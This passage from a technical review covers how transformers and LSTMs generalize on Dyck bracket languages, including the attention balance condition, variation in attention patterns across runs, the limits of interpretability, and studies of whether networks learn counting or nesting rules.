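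Length is a more serious problem. Under the same generator, an average string from Dyck-(20, 10) has about 40 symbols, while an average string from Dyck-(20, 20) that reaches depth 10 has about 380. The cap at 512 narrows this gap, but it remains large. Strings with several hundred symbols are rare in training, so the vectors for later positions have had little training, and the averaged depth signal is weaker than it usually was in training. The model may fail on a closer at depth 14 and position 400 because of its depth, its position or both. Comparing closers at the same position but different depths would help separate the two causes.

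Scoring one closer at a time is also lenient, because the network always receives the correct string up to that point. Yu and colleagues asked their attention network to write all the closers needed to finish a prefix. Under training conditions, it got the first closer right 99.9% of the time and the whole sequence right 97.8% of the time. On deeper strings, accuracy on the first closer held steady, but accuracy on whole sequences collapsed soon after the training depth. In one example, a network trained to depth 10 had to finish a prefix of depth 20. Its attention matched the first nine closers to their openers, then jumped to the beginning of the string, and the network ended the sequence early. It never had to write more than ten closers in training, so the number of steps, rather than the depth of any one bracket, may have caused the failure.

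### Varying length and depth separately

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) had already used a cleaner design in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, which compared LSTMs and transformers on strings with two, three and four bracket types. They trained the models on 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols, once with no limit on depth and once with a limit of 10. The longer test strings had the same depth condition as the training strings.

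The scoring was the same as in the 2020 study of Dyck-1 by the same researchers. A string counted as correct only if every prediction in it was right, and the percentages are averages over the five best settings.

| Types | Network | Any depth, 2–50 | Any depth, 52–100 | Depth up to 10, 2–50 | Depth up to 10, 52–100 | Depth up to 10, 102–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | LSTM | 99.5 | 75.1 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 96.0 |
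| 2 | Transformer | 95.1 | 21.8 | 99.9 | 92.1 | 36.3 |
| 3 | LSTM | 97.3 | 54.0 | 99.7 | 96.3 | 89.5 |
| 3 | Transformer | 87.7 | 26.2 | 90.1 | 48.9 | 6.4 |
| 4 | LSTM | 97.8 | 50.7 | 99.9 | 95.1 | 87.0 |
| 4 | Transformer | 92.7 | 36.6 | 94.4 | 49.3 | 5.6 |

For the LSTMs, depth was the main obstacle. They handled strings of 52 to 100 symbols easily when the depth limit stayed the same, but struggled when the strings could also nest more deeply than in training. A fixed-size memory would produce this pattern. Bhattamishra and colleagues constructed a recurrent network that stores the stack as base-4 numbers, one for each kind of stack symbol. Opening a bracket shifts every number's digits one place to the right, which takes two more bits per number, and closing it frees those bits. Longer strings therefore need more memory only if they nest more deeply. The trained LSTMs may not work this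 way, but a small probe could read the depth from their internal state with 100% accuracy.

The transformers failed at greater lengths even with the depth limit in place. The researchers suggest that this was because the networks received positional encodings they had not trained on, but that can't explain all the results in the table. With two bracket types, transformers got 21.8% of the strings of 52 to 100 symbols right without a depth limit and 92.1% with one, although the positions were equally unfamiliar in both cases. Much of the failure without a limit was probably due to depth. However, the networks being compared had different training sets, and the difference in accuracy is much smaller with four bracket types.

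Under this strict scoring, if errors are independent, a model needs about 99.2% accuracy per symbol to get 36.3% of strings with about 126 symbols right. These percentages are therefore not comparable with Friedman and colleagues' 75%, which is accuracy per closing bracket.

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on strings of 2 to 100 symbols with depths up to 15, then tested them on five sets of strings in the same length range, with maximum depths of 16 to 20. Accuracy fell gradually with each additional level for both, but the transformers did better than the LSTMs. The LSTMs did better on longer strings. This reversal fits the idea that a transformer looks up earlier brackets instead of storing the whole stack.

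A gradual decline is also evidence against a lookup memorised per depth, which would fail completely at depth 16. But even with the length range fixed, the deeper test strings differ from the training strings in more than depth. A string of at most 100 symbols that reaches depth 20 has to gain depth much faster than a typical string of that length, so it contains longer runs of opening brackets than the training strings usually did.

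### Longer training or deeper training strings

Friedman and colleagues stopped training after 100,000 steps. Murty and colleagues trained larger transformers on the same language for 400,000 steps, with 4 heads, a width of 512 and between 2 and 10 layers. Accuracy on unseen structures kept improving long after accuracy on strings like those in training had levelled off. On two tasks with English sentences, earlier work had stopped training early and reported accuracies below 20%, but longer training raised average accuracy to 80%. Friedman and colleagues saw a similar delay on bracket structures.

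Neither result shows that longer training improves depth generalization, because Murty and colleagues never tested strings deeper than 10, and the unseen structures in the later study also stayed within the training bound. Each additional training step gives the network information about test strings within that bound, but training never includes an example at depth 11, however long it runs.

Longer training might still help indirectly. In the English tasks, the weights kept growing and attention concentrated on fewer positions as training went on. If the same happened in a bracket network, less attention would go to rival openers. But one-hot attention, the limit of this process when the ranking of scores is fixed, improved Friedman and colleagues' networks only slightly. Any larger gain would have to come from a better ranking, which means depth codes that stay farther apart past depth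 10.

Training on deeper strings supplies the missing examples, but it can make a network worse at generalizing to longer strings. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) trained a transformer of width 64 on expressions with at most one level of brackets. The network was perfect on flat expressions of length 1,000 but got 0% on `((id))`, which has only five symbols, so length can't be the cause. With only one level of nesting in training, it had far less to extrapolate from than a network that had learned ten. After deeper strings were added to the training set, the network handled pure nesting up to depth 7 but no longer generalized to longer expressions. The paper's other architecture showed the same trade-off between length and depth.

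Networks trained on deep strings can still fail on new strings of the same kind. The rotary networks of Altabaa and colleagues solved new strings of 256 bracket pairs when depth was limited to 4, but without a depth limit they solved strings only up to 64 pairs, with either one or two bracket types. In the test with short training strings and longer test strings, only one of 135 runs solved strings with one bracket type and no depth limit at every size up to 256 pairs. That network had a start token and no positional encoding, and with a single bracket type it never had to find the right opener.

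## Same accuracy, different attention patterns

In Friedman and colleagues' networks, the second layer's head gave most of its weight to the latest unmatched opener, which made the matching method fairly easy to work out. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, found that networks can match brackets accurately with attention patterns that look nothing like this. They also found another reason for failure on longer strings. Closed pairs can leave a small residue in the head's output, which grows with every pair.

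### Short training strings and long test strings

Wen and colleagues trained networks with two layers and one head per layer on Dyck-(2, 4) strings of fewer than 28 symbols. They measured accuracy as the share of closing brackets that a network predicted correctly from the preceding symbols. Every network reached at least 97% on new strings like those in training. On prefixes of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length, accuracy ranged from a little over 80% to nearly 100%. That range includes networks trained with a penalty designed to help.

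A network can score about 80% without learning to match brackets that aren't adjacent. By a random-walk calculation, about five in eight closers in long Dyck-(2, 4) strings come directly after their own openers, where copying the type of the previous symbol is enough. A network that got these right and guessed the rest would score about 81%, close to what the weakest networks scored. One that got these right and scored 90% overall would be right on 73% of the closers that require attention, where guessing gives 50%.

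For this test, the researchers replaced the first layer with a "minimal first layer" of fixed vectors that contained only each bracket's type and depth. Dyck-(2, 4) has 17 such vectors: eight for openers, eight for closers and one for the start token. At position 450, the second layer receives the same 17 vectors as in training, but many more copies of them. An inaccurate depth signal or an unfamiliar position vector therefore can't explain the errors.

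### What a closed pair should contribute

A closed pair does not change the stack, so the next closer must be round after either `(` or `([][]`. Yao and colleagues' hand-built head ignores closed pairs by favoring later openers, but a head whose input encodes only bracket type and depth cannot do this. In `()(()`, for example, the openers at positions 1 and 3 have identical vectors because both are round and at depth 1. The head must give them equal weight even though the first has already been closed, so the closer at position 2 has to cancel the first opener.

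Write a for an opener, b for its closer and q for the position making the prediction. The attention score from q to a is s(q, a), and the value vector of a is vₐ. Before softmax divides by the total weight, the pair adds

e^s(q,a) · vₐ + e^s(q,b) · v_b

to the head's output. The balance condition requires this sum to be zero for every kind of matched pair and every closing bracket that could be q. (The condition ignores the part of each vector that layer normalization removes when it subtracts the mean.) Softmax divides both terms by the same total, so it doesn't affect whether they cancel.

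If the opener gets twice as much weight as its closer, the closer's value must be −2 times the opener's. The values are the same for every q, so the ratio of the weights must be too, which means the score gap s(q, a) − s(q, b) must be the same from every closing bracket. This restriction is weak because it applies only to the gap within each pair. The head can still give more weight to one bracket type or depth than another, and it doesn't have to single out the stack top.

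### Inserting pairs until the signal disappears

To see why the condition is necessary, take two strings, one starting with a round opener and the other with a square one, each followed by m copies of `[]`. In each string, the next closer must match the first opener. The strings differ only in that opener, and both end in `]` at depth 1, so only the first opener's contribution to the head's output can distinguish them.

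If that contribution is s and each inserted pair leaves a residue r, the head's output is proportional to s + m·r. In the architecture the theory describes, layer normalization rescales this output to a fixed length before the residual connection adds the position's own vector. As m grows, the rescaled output approaches the direction of r for both strings. The feed-forward layers then receive almost the same input for both and cannot give different answers, so the network can be right at every length only if r is exactly zero. Wen and colleagues compare this argument to the pumping lemma, a classic result that shows the limits of finite-state machines by repeating part of a string.

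Suppose, for example, that s has length 1 and that r has length 0.1 and is perpendicular to s. The third column shows how much of the signal remains after an even average that includes the start token, if the pairs cancel exactly.

| Inserted pairs m | Symbols in the prefix | Balanced signal before normalization | Balanced signal after normalization | Signal after normalization with residue 0.1 |
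|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.995 |
| 12 | 25 | 0.038 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 101 | 0.0098 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 401 | 0.0025 | 1 | 0.05 |

At training lengths, the signal never falls below 0.64, so training puts little pressure on the network to remove the residue. At 401 symbols, the signal is 0.05, which a feed-forward layer tuned to values of 0.64 or more may treat as zero.

Random strings are usually less harmful than this example because they contain pairs of different types at different depths. If the residues point in unrelated directions and average to zero, their sum grows like the square root of m, so the signal after 200 pairs would still be about 0.58. A test string that repeats one kind of pair can therefore reveal a residue that would go unnoticed in random strings of the same length. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*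 uses a similar test, in which a random run of openers precedes an endless series of short pairs.

### Why normalization fixes dilution but not the residue

Dilution of the depth average d/i and the residue both weaken a signal as the string grows, but normalization corrects only the dilution. Dilution shrinks the whole output by the same factor, so rescaling restores it, as the balanced columns of the table show. The residue changes the proportions within the output, which rescaling leaves unchanged.

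According to Wen and colleagues, the standard GPT design adds the attention output to the position's own vector before normalizing, so dilution remains even if all pairs cancel exactly. They conclude that such a network with a minimal first layer generally cannot be perfect at every length, even if it satisfies the balance condition.

Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, measured how much it helps to normalize directly after attention. They trained one-layer networks on sets of at most 16 items and tested them on up to 16,384. The tasks did not depend on order, so positional encoding played no part. On a dictionary lookup task, normalization raised accuracy from 52.9% to 57.7% with 2,048 items and from 17.8% to 22.4% with 16,384 items.

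Normalization kept the overall spread of the output fairly stable, but each entry still varied less across inputs as the sets grew. A part of the output that does not shrink could cause this and would act much like the residue, although Li and colleagues did not analyze their networks this way.

### Exact balance and approximate balance

Wen and colleagues proved two theorems about second layers that receive only type and depth. The theorem for unlimited length shows that a network must satisfy the balance condition exactly to predict optimally on strings of every length. As a partial converse, if the vectors for different types and depths are linearly independent, any attention scores with constant gaps within pairs can be part of an optimal network, given suitable value vectors and a six-layer feed-forward network whose width grows with k²D².

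The theorem for finite length covers a network that is almost optimal on strings of length N and whose feed-forward layers can't turn a small change in input into a large change in output. In such a network, the residue of any pair, relative to the size of the output on a short string of openers, is at most a constant divided by N. A string of length N has room for about N/2 closed pairs, so a residue of order 1/N per pair adds up to a constant, which the network can tolerate. At 16 times the length, the same residue per pair can add up to 16 times as much.

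The finite-length theorem does not strictly apply to the trained networks. It requires N to be greater than 8D, which is 32 for Dyck-(2, 4), and the training strings were shorter. It also requires an extremely small loss, because any one string may be very rare and the average loss must be tiny to guarantee a good prediction on it. With two bracket types and equal chances of opening and closing, the loss must be below a small constant times (1/16)^N, which is less than 10⁻³⁹ at N = 33. The theorem explains why short training strings tolerate some imbalance, but it doesn't predict how much imbalance remains after ordinary training.

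### Solving the task with uniform attention

Equal attention to every earlier symbol satisfies the score condition because the gap within every pair is zero. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with uniform attention in both layers can handle Dyck-(k, D) strings of any length. The network needs a causal mask and a start token but no positional encoding.

The first layer computes the averaged depth signal and the start token's weight, and normalizing them together removes the dependence on position, as in the counting network. A feed-forward layer then combines depth with bracket type. The second layer has a separate slot for each type at each level of nesting. An opener adds 1 to its slot, and its closer subtracts 1. After the prefix `([()][]`, the slot for round brackets at level 1 holds 1 because the first `(` is still open, and all other slots hold 0.

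| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | [ | ( | ) | ] | [ | ] |
| Slot | Round, level 1 | Square, level 2 | Round, level 3 | Round, level 3 | Square, level 2 | Square, level 2 | Square, level 2 |
| Change | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

After position 7, the only nonzero slot is the one for round brackets at level 1, which holds a count of 1, so if the next token is a closing bracket, it must be round. Softmax divides this count by 8, the number of tokens including the start token, and normalization scales it back up. At depth d, each of the d occupied slots has a value of about 1/√d after normalization, at any string length. The feed-forward layers read the slot at the current depth. The C-RASP program that keeps a pair of counts for each type and level uses the same method, so the network would also fail at the first unseen depth.

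To test this result, the researchers fixed all attention scores at zero and trained the remaining weights. The networks reached more than 99% accuracy. Their attention maps contain no information about nesting, because the weights within each row are equal. The networks solve the task with their value vectors and feed-forward layers.

### Differences between training runs

Even if a perfect solution with uniform attention exists, training might never find anything like it, so Wen and colleagues measured how much attention patterns varied in practice. They gave the same string to two networks that differed only in their random starting weights and summed the squared differences between their attention weights. The test string, `[[[[]]]](((())))`, contains both bracket types at every depth. The table gives averages over 40 random starts.

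| Network | Average difference between attention patterns |
|---|---|
| Standard, with a linear positional encoding | 2.20 |
| Standard, without positional encoding | 2.27 |
| Fixed first layer with a separate code for each type and depth | 0.24 |
| Random attention patterns, for comparison | 2.85 |

The standard networks' attention patterns differed from one another almost as much as random patterns do. With a fixed first layer, patterns from different random starts were much more alike, and the researchers suggest that this constraint limits the choice of solutions. But changing the learning rate or the encoding of bracket type and depth still produced very different patterns, most of them unlike a stack.

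A fixed first layer forces some of this departure from stack-like attention, because a head that receives only type and depth can't distinguish an unclosed opening bracket from a closed one with the same type and depth. The standard networks with a positional encoding are better evidence, because they could have learned to attend more to the latest opening bracket, but many reached at least 97% accuracy without doing so.

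Attention patterns can differ by more than the random baseline, because random patterns spread their weight over many positions and so differ only moderately from one another. Two heads that each put all their weight on one position, but choose different positions, differ by 2 in every row, so the difference can reach 38 over a string of 19 symbols. In further experiments with strings of that length, the differences in later layers were far above the random baseline of 3.33.

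| Language | Two layers: layer 1 | Two layers: layer 2 | Three layers: layer 1 | Three layers: layer 2 | Three layers: layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(2, 4) | 0.05 | 7.7 | 0.07 | 5.1 | 24.1 |
| Dyck-(2, 8) | 0.09 | 7.6 | 0.06 | 5.6 | 23.6 |
| Dyck-(3, 4) | 0.18 | 9.3 | 0.23 | 8.4 | 25.7 |
| Dyck-(3, 8) | 0.18 | 7.0 | 0.15 | 6.3 | 25.5 |

First-layer attention patterns are very similar across networks. In the three-layer networks, first-layer attention was close to uniform, which a head needs to compute the averaged depth signal. But attention usually starts out almost uniform when the initial weights are small, so the patterns may be similar partly because training changed this layer little. The last layers differ greatly, which suggests that many heads there attend sharply to different places.

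Two-layer networks trained on prefixes differed more in their attention patterns than those trained on complete strings, with average differences of 14.51 without positional encoding and 11.92 with it. Some of the networks without positional encoding attended mainly to the current symbol and others mainly to the start of the string. All of them still scored at least 97%.

### A penalty for reacting to closed brackets

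If residues cause the errors on long strings, reducing them in training should help. Wen and colleagues added a penalty that compares a network's outputs for a string s with its outputs for s when r nested bracket pairs come before it, with r chosen at random from 1 to D. For example, the network reads `([])` and then `[()]([])`, and the penalty is the mean squared difference between its outputs on the shared part `([])`.

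Each larger block size adds a level to the penalty. A block with one pair penalizes the residue at level 1. A block with two nested pairs penalizes the sum of the residues at levels 1 and 2, so if the residue at level 1 is zero, the one at level 2 must become zero too. Blocks of up to D nested pairs therefore cover every level. Computing the penalty doesn't require correct answers, since it only compares the network with itself. For Dyck-(2, 4), it adds at most eight symbols to a string, so any gain at 400 to 500 symbols does not come from training on strings of that length.

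To measure the effect, the researchers defined the balance violation as the size of a pair's residue divided by the size of the output on a short string, averaged over types and depths. It ranged from about 0.2 to 1.6 in the trained networks. Among networks with ordinary training, those with larger violations tended to be less accurate on long strings. The penalty reduced the violation and improved accuracy on long strings.

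The measured violations are larger than the simple calculation with one repeated pair would allow. In that calculation, a violation of 0.2 would leave only about 2.5% of the signal after 200 pairs. In random strings, the residues probably cancel in part, and the feed-forward layers may be able to use quite faint signals. The networks with the smallest violations were still generally the most accurate.

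For networks trained on prefixes, the violation did not predict accuracy on long strings, which weakens the case that the residue is the main cause of every failure on long strings. The penalty still reduced the violation in these networks and improved their accuracy substantially. It trains a network to ignore closed brackets, which the network could do through balance or in other ways, such as giving closed pairs almost no weight.

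### Reading a mechanism from attention

A network can have a correct method even if its attention map is flat or irregular, as the uniform solution proves. A map that looks meaningful can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer network to copy bracket strings, and it exceeded 90% accuracy. Its head appeared to attend only to closing brackets, but this pattern does not explain the copying, because a network can copy through the residual connection alone.

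Looking at weight matrices one at a time has similar limits. Wen and colleagues proved that setting some weights to zero in a sufficiently large random network can, with high probability, produce a close approximation of any given smaller network. Two networks that compute different functions can therefore be identical in any single weight matrix. The proof shows only that such networks can exist, and ordinary training does not produce networks this way.

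The researchers' proofs concern the existence of solutions, not how often training finds them, and interpretable patterns can still emerge. They object to drawing conclusions from one component in isolation, but see no conflict with work that traces a whole circuit (the set of parts that together produce a behaviour) through one particular network. In some other bracket experiments, attention patterns do predict how networks behave on unfamiliar strings.

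Sharma and colleagues found much more regular attention in two-layer, one-head networks trained on Dyck-(20, 10) and harder languages. In their main networks, the second layer put about 98% or more of its attention weight on the stack top, where an even spread would put about 1.3%. They also blocked attention from each closing-bracket prediction to the stack top. On the harder languages, this lowered accuracy on pairs at least 10 positions apart by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random position lowered it by about 1 point.

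The difference between the two studies may come from the languages they used. The method with a slot for each type and level needs 8 slots for Dyck-(2, 4) and 200 for Dyck-(20, 10). Wen and colleagues' networks had 50 numbers at each position, while Sharma and colleagues' had 16 to 64. A network can pack more features into a vector than the vector has entries, but looking up one opener needs much less space when there are many types. The known constructions differ in the same way. According to Hayakawa and Sato, the width of Wen and colleagues' construction grows with k²D², which is 64 for Dyck-(2, 4) and 40,000 for Dyck-(20, 10), while the width of Hayakawa and Sato's construction grows only with log k.

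Training length may matter as well. The strings in Sharma and colleagues' main training set averaged 146 symbols and ran up to 512, so any residue would have done more harm during training than in strings of fewer than 28 symbols. Neither study separated the effect of training length from that of the number of bracket types, so it is unclear which one produces stack-like attention.

Even on Dyck-(20, 10), training did not always find the same solution. From one random initialization, Sharma and colleagues' network reached similar accuracy with the specialized attention in the first layer instead of the second. Blocking attention only in the second layer might have wrongly suggested that this network did not look up the top of the stack.

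Intervening on a network's internal parts gives stronger evidence than inspecting them, but it doesn't always identify a single algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and several algorithms passed tests comparing their intermediate steps with the effects of changing the network's internal values.

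## Counting brackets or checking their nesting

Wen and colleagues' networks matched brackets in different ways, but their training labels fitted only one rule. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on strings that two different rules label identically, then tested them on strings where the rules give opposite answers.

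### Two rules with the same training labels

The strings have one bracket type and at most 40 symbols. The network reads the whole string and classifies it as valid or invalid at an end token. The equal-count rule accepts a string if it has as many closers as openers. The nested rule also requires that the depth never fall below zero, so it rejects strings such as `())(`, which the equal-count rule accepts.

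Li and colleagues excluded strings with equal counts but improper nesting from the training data. Half of the training strings were properly nested and half had unequal counts, so either rule classifies all of them correctly. The exclusion matters because about one in six random invalid strings of length 20 has equal counts. The test set consisted of 1,000 of the excluded strings, all of which the equal-count rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects.

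A third rule, the first-symbol rule, accepts any string that begins with an opener.

| String | Set | Equal-count rule | Nested rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Training | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| `()))` | Training | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
| `))()` | Training | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| `())(` | Test | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
| `)(()` | Test | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |

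In this third kind of shift, only the combination of equal counts and bad nesting is new. The test strings are no deeper than the training strings and come from the same range of lengths. Depths below zero also occur in training, in strings with unequal counts.

The test therefore identifies the learned rule more directly than a depth or length test does. An error on a longer string may come from unfamiliar position input or dilution instead of a wrong rule. Those problems don't arise at familiar lengths, so a network that accepts `())(` there is not checking nesting.

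Rejecting the test strings is weaker evidence that a network checks nesting, because every test string is invalid and a network that rejected anything unfamiliar would also score 100%. Early in training, the networks tended to reject the test strings. Li and colleagues suggest this happened because the invalid training strings were much more varied than the valid ones.

### Three clusters of networks

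The networks had one, two or three layers, with two or four heads per layer and a vector of 64 numbers at each position. Li and colleagues also varied weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, using strengths of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. They trained each combination from five random starting points and with three orderings of the data. Each network was trained for five passes over 200,000 distinct strings. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in training.

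The networks' accuracy on the test strings ranged from 0% to 100%. Li and colleagues grouped the networks by their answers to individual test strings and found three clusters, one for each rule in the table above.

| Layers | Networks | Accepted every test string | Followed the first-symbol rule | Rejected at least 90% of test strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
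| 3 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

The researchers take the clusters as support for earlier claims that a network either follows a rule or doesn't, with no continuum in between. The counts fit that claim well for one-layer networks, but 158 of all 270 networks fall outside the last three columns. Some of these are close to a pure rule, including 15 three-layer networks that rejected some, but fewer than 10%, of the test strings. Others are well inside the range, and only three networks rejected every test string.

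The 18 first-symbol networks scored about 55%, which is the share of test strings that begin with a closer. Half of all equal-count strings begin with one, and removing the properly nested strings, which all begin with an opener, raises the share to 55% at length 20. The average score alone could be mistaken for evidence of a half-learned nesting rule, so the first-symbol rule had to be identified from the strings the networks accepted.

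The first-symbol rule gets only about 75% of the training distribution right, so these networks must use something better on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others. All 18 networks were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded parts. Many one-layer networks that ended with the equal-count rule also passed through a phase of about 55% accuracy. The researchers could check answers to individual strings at only five saved points in training, so some of those phases may have had another cause.

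### Layers, weight decay and chance

No one-layer network learned the nested rule. The depth after position j depends on every symbol up to j, but the first layer's key and value at j contain only the symbol at j and its position. The end token can compare the total numbers of opening and closing brackets in one step, but it can't pick out the positions where the depth was negative. The one-layer recognizer that Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal built in 2020 avoids this problem because it gives a verdict at every position. A classifier that answers only at the end token needs another layer to combine those verdicts.

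One layer may still be enough in principle, though training didn't find such a solution. A vector of 64 numbers has room for all 40 symbols, and the feed-forward layer could then check them. The one-layer width bound from Bhattamishra and colleagues, which concerns two bracket types, would not rule this out at such short lengths.

Weight decay made networks of the same size behave more alike, but it pushed networks of different sizes towards different rules. With one layer, every network trained with weight decay learned the equal-count rule, while 18 of the 30 trained without it followed the first-symbol rule. With two layers, weight decay favored nesting, and at the strongest setting all the networks learned the nesting rule at least approximately. With three layers, it favored counting again. If weight decay selects the simplest rule, which rule is simplest depends on the number of layers.

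The number of heads per layer had no detectable effect, but in some cases changing only the random starting point or the order of the data moved test accuracy by more than 90 points. Networks that settled on checking nesting often did so long after they had mastered the training distribution, a delay similar to the one Murty and colleagues found for bracket structures.

Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, and every one that mastered the training distribution scored above 60% on the test strings. An LSTM computes the depth at every position before it reaches the final count.

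### Heads that track violations

Li and colleagues then asked whether a network's attention on familiar strings could predict which rule it would follow on the test strings. They examined the end token's attention to violations, the positions where closers outnumber openers so far. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold on these attention weights separates all violations from all other positions. A head is hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

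The standard is strict because randomly ordered weights would separate the two groups in only about one of every 7,800 strings with 20 symbols and five violations.

Hierarchical heads come in two kinds. A violation-detecting head always gives more weight to violations. A sign-matching head gives more weight to positions whose status matches that of the last bracket, so it favors violations if the whole string has too many closers and the other positions otherwise. A dot product can easily produce sign matching if the query contains the sign of the final depth and each key contains the sign of the depth at its own position, since the score is then high where the signs agree. The averaged depth signal supplies these signs at every length.

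Among networks that had hierarchical heads on familiar strings, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads, 8% had both and 2% had neither. No network had a hierarchical head in its first layer, as expected, because the first layer's keys contain no depth information.

### Predicting the rule from familiar strings

Li and colleagues counted a network as nested, meaning that it followed the nested rule, if it rejected more than half of the test strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head were nested, and 68% of the nested networks had such a head. The other nested networks show that the rule doesn't require a hierarchical head. Li and colleagues link them to the uniform-attention solution of Wen and colleagues.

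The 96% is less impressive than it looks because two-layer networks rarely followed the equal-count rule. A better test compares predictions based on the heads with guesses based on the training settings. Li and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen nested network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, where chance is 0.5. The third method in the table is a classifier that used general statistics of the end token's attention, such as its center and largest weight, but not the definition of a violation.

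| Information used | Networks with familiar settings | Networks with a new combination of layers and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The number of layers and the weight decay predict which rule a network learned better than anything inside the network when the settings are familiar, but they are almost useless for new settings, where the attention patterns still help. The measure of hierarchical heads is based on the nesting rule, yet it predicts slightly less well than statistics that make no reference to nesting. The attention patterns therefore contain some information about the learned rule, but that information may not come from the heads' response to nesting violations itself.

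### Removing the attention patterns

To test whether the heads carry out the rule they predict, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens and compared each network's accuracy before and after the change. A network can in principle still check nesting with this uniform attention.

Removing the violation-detecting heads made networks worse at rejecting the test strings, as one would expect if those heads helped carry out the rule. Removing the sign-matching heads made networks better at it, even though these heads predicted the nested rule about as well as the violation-detecting heads did. Removing the heads one at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects, as did replacing each head's attention with its average over the test strings.

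This split appears only if the heads are sorted by their behavior on the test strings. When they were sorted by their behavior on familiar strings, removing either kind tended to lower test accuracy. Every test string ends at depth zero, so a sign-matching head should favor the positions that are not violations. One reason for the different result is that 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favoring violations on the test strings. No violation-detecting head switched the other way. A researcher with only familiar strings could therefore predict the network's rule, but not which heads would help or hinder it.

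The definitions suggest why sign-matching heads hinder nesting on the test strings:

| Final depth | Strings | Sign-matching head favors | Violation-detecting head favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below zero | Training, invalid | Violations | Violations |
| Zero | Training, valid | No violations to separate | No violations to separate |
| Zero | Test, invalid | Other positions | Violations |
| Above zero | Training, invalid | Other positions | Violations |

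In `())(`, the only violation is at position 3. A sign-matching head gives that position less weight than any other bracket, so the end token receives little evidence of the violation. Even attention would give position 3 a sixth of the weight, counting the start and end tokens. Training never penalises the head for underweighting violations, because training strings that end at depth zero have none and those that end above zero are invalid on their count alone. Li and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but suggest that the heads are either a side effect of learning the nested rule or parts that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Weight decay made these heads more common, which counts against the idea that they are leftovers from early training.

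On familiar strings, removing all the attention patterns lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average. The effects on familiar strings and on test strings had a correlation of 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup mechanisms that make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable elsewhere. A simpler explanation may account for part of the result. Counting and checking nesting give the same answer on every familiar string, so a network that fell back from checking nesting to counting would lose no accuracy there, and an ablation test on these strings can't detect that switch. Li and colleagues conclude that finding no effect from an ablation is only weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

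The reversal does not always hold. Li and colleagues also studied 79 larger transformers trained to turn English statements into questions, where one rule moves the first auxiliary verb and another moves the main one. A head that attended to the main verb predicted the second rule, but removing it changed test accuracy by less than one point on average. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that features with a distinctive causal role were the most robust predictors of whether a language model's answers were correct. This doesn't contradict the bracket result, because predicting whether one answer is correct is a different task from predicting which of two rules a network follows.

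### Choosing the rule through the training data

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried to control which rule a network learns on the same bracket task. They changed only the mix of training strings, and every string they added still had the same label under both rules.

Their method starts from the local learning coefficient, λ, a measure of complexity. A trained network is surrounded by a region of weight settings whose loss is within some small tolerance of the network's own. If halving the tolerance shrinks that region's volume by a factor of 2^λ, the coefficient is λ. A low value means that many weights can vary without raising the loss much.

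In Bayesian statistics, when two solutions fit n training examples equally well, the odds in favor of the simpler one are roughly

n^(difference in λ),

ignoring smaller terms. With 200,000 training strings and a difference of 0.5, that is about 450 to 1. Ordinary training is not Bayesian sampling, and Wang and Murfet state that the link between the two is a hypothesis with some support. If it holds, raising the λ of the unwanted rule should make training less likely to find it.

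To learn which strings raise λ, they took a finished network and used noisy training steps to sample many weight settings close to it. Counting a string x more heavily in the loss makes settings that do badly on x rarer. If those settings have a low overall loss, the average loss around the network rises, and so does λ. The susceptibility χ(x) measures this effect as minus the covariance, across the sampled settings, between the overall loss and the loss on x minus the overall loss.

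Wang and Murfet computed one susceptibility for nested networks and one for equal-count networks. To favor nesting, the best change in a string's weight is approximately proportional to

χ(x) for equal-count − χ(x) for nested.

This holds exactly if the two sets of susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equally large. Strings with a positive difference should push training towards nesting, and those with a negative difference towards counting.

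### Almost nested and almost equal strings

Wang and Murfet measured 1,024 training strings on 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained. They then averaged the susceptibilities over the three networks with the highest test accuracy, about 91%, and the three with the lowest, between 0% and 11%. The most extreme invalid strings fell into two types that a person could describe:

- An "almost nested" string is a valid string followed by two extra closers, such as `(())()))`. These strings raised λ more for nested networks.
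- An "almost equal" string has two more openers than closers or the reverse, and its depth is below zero for at least as many steps as it is above. An example is `)())()`. These strings raised λ more for equal-count networks.

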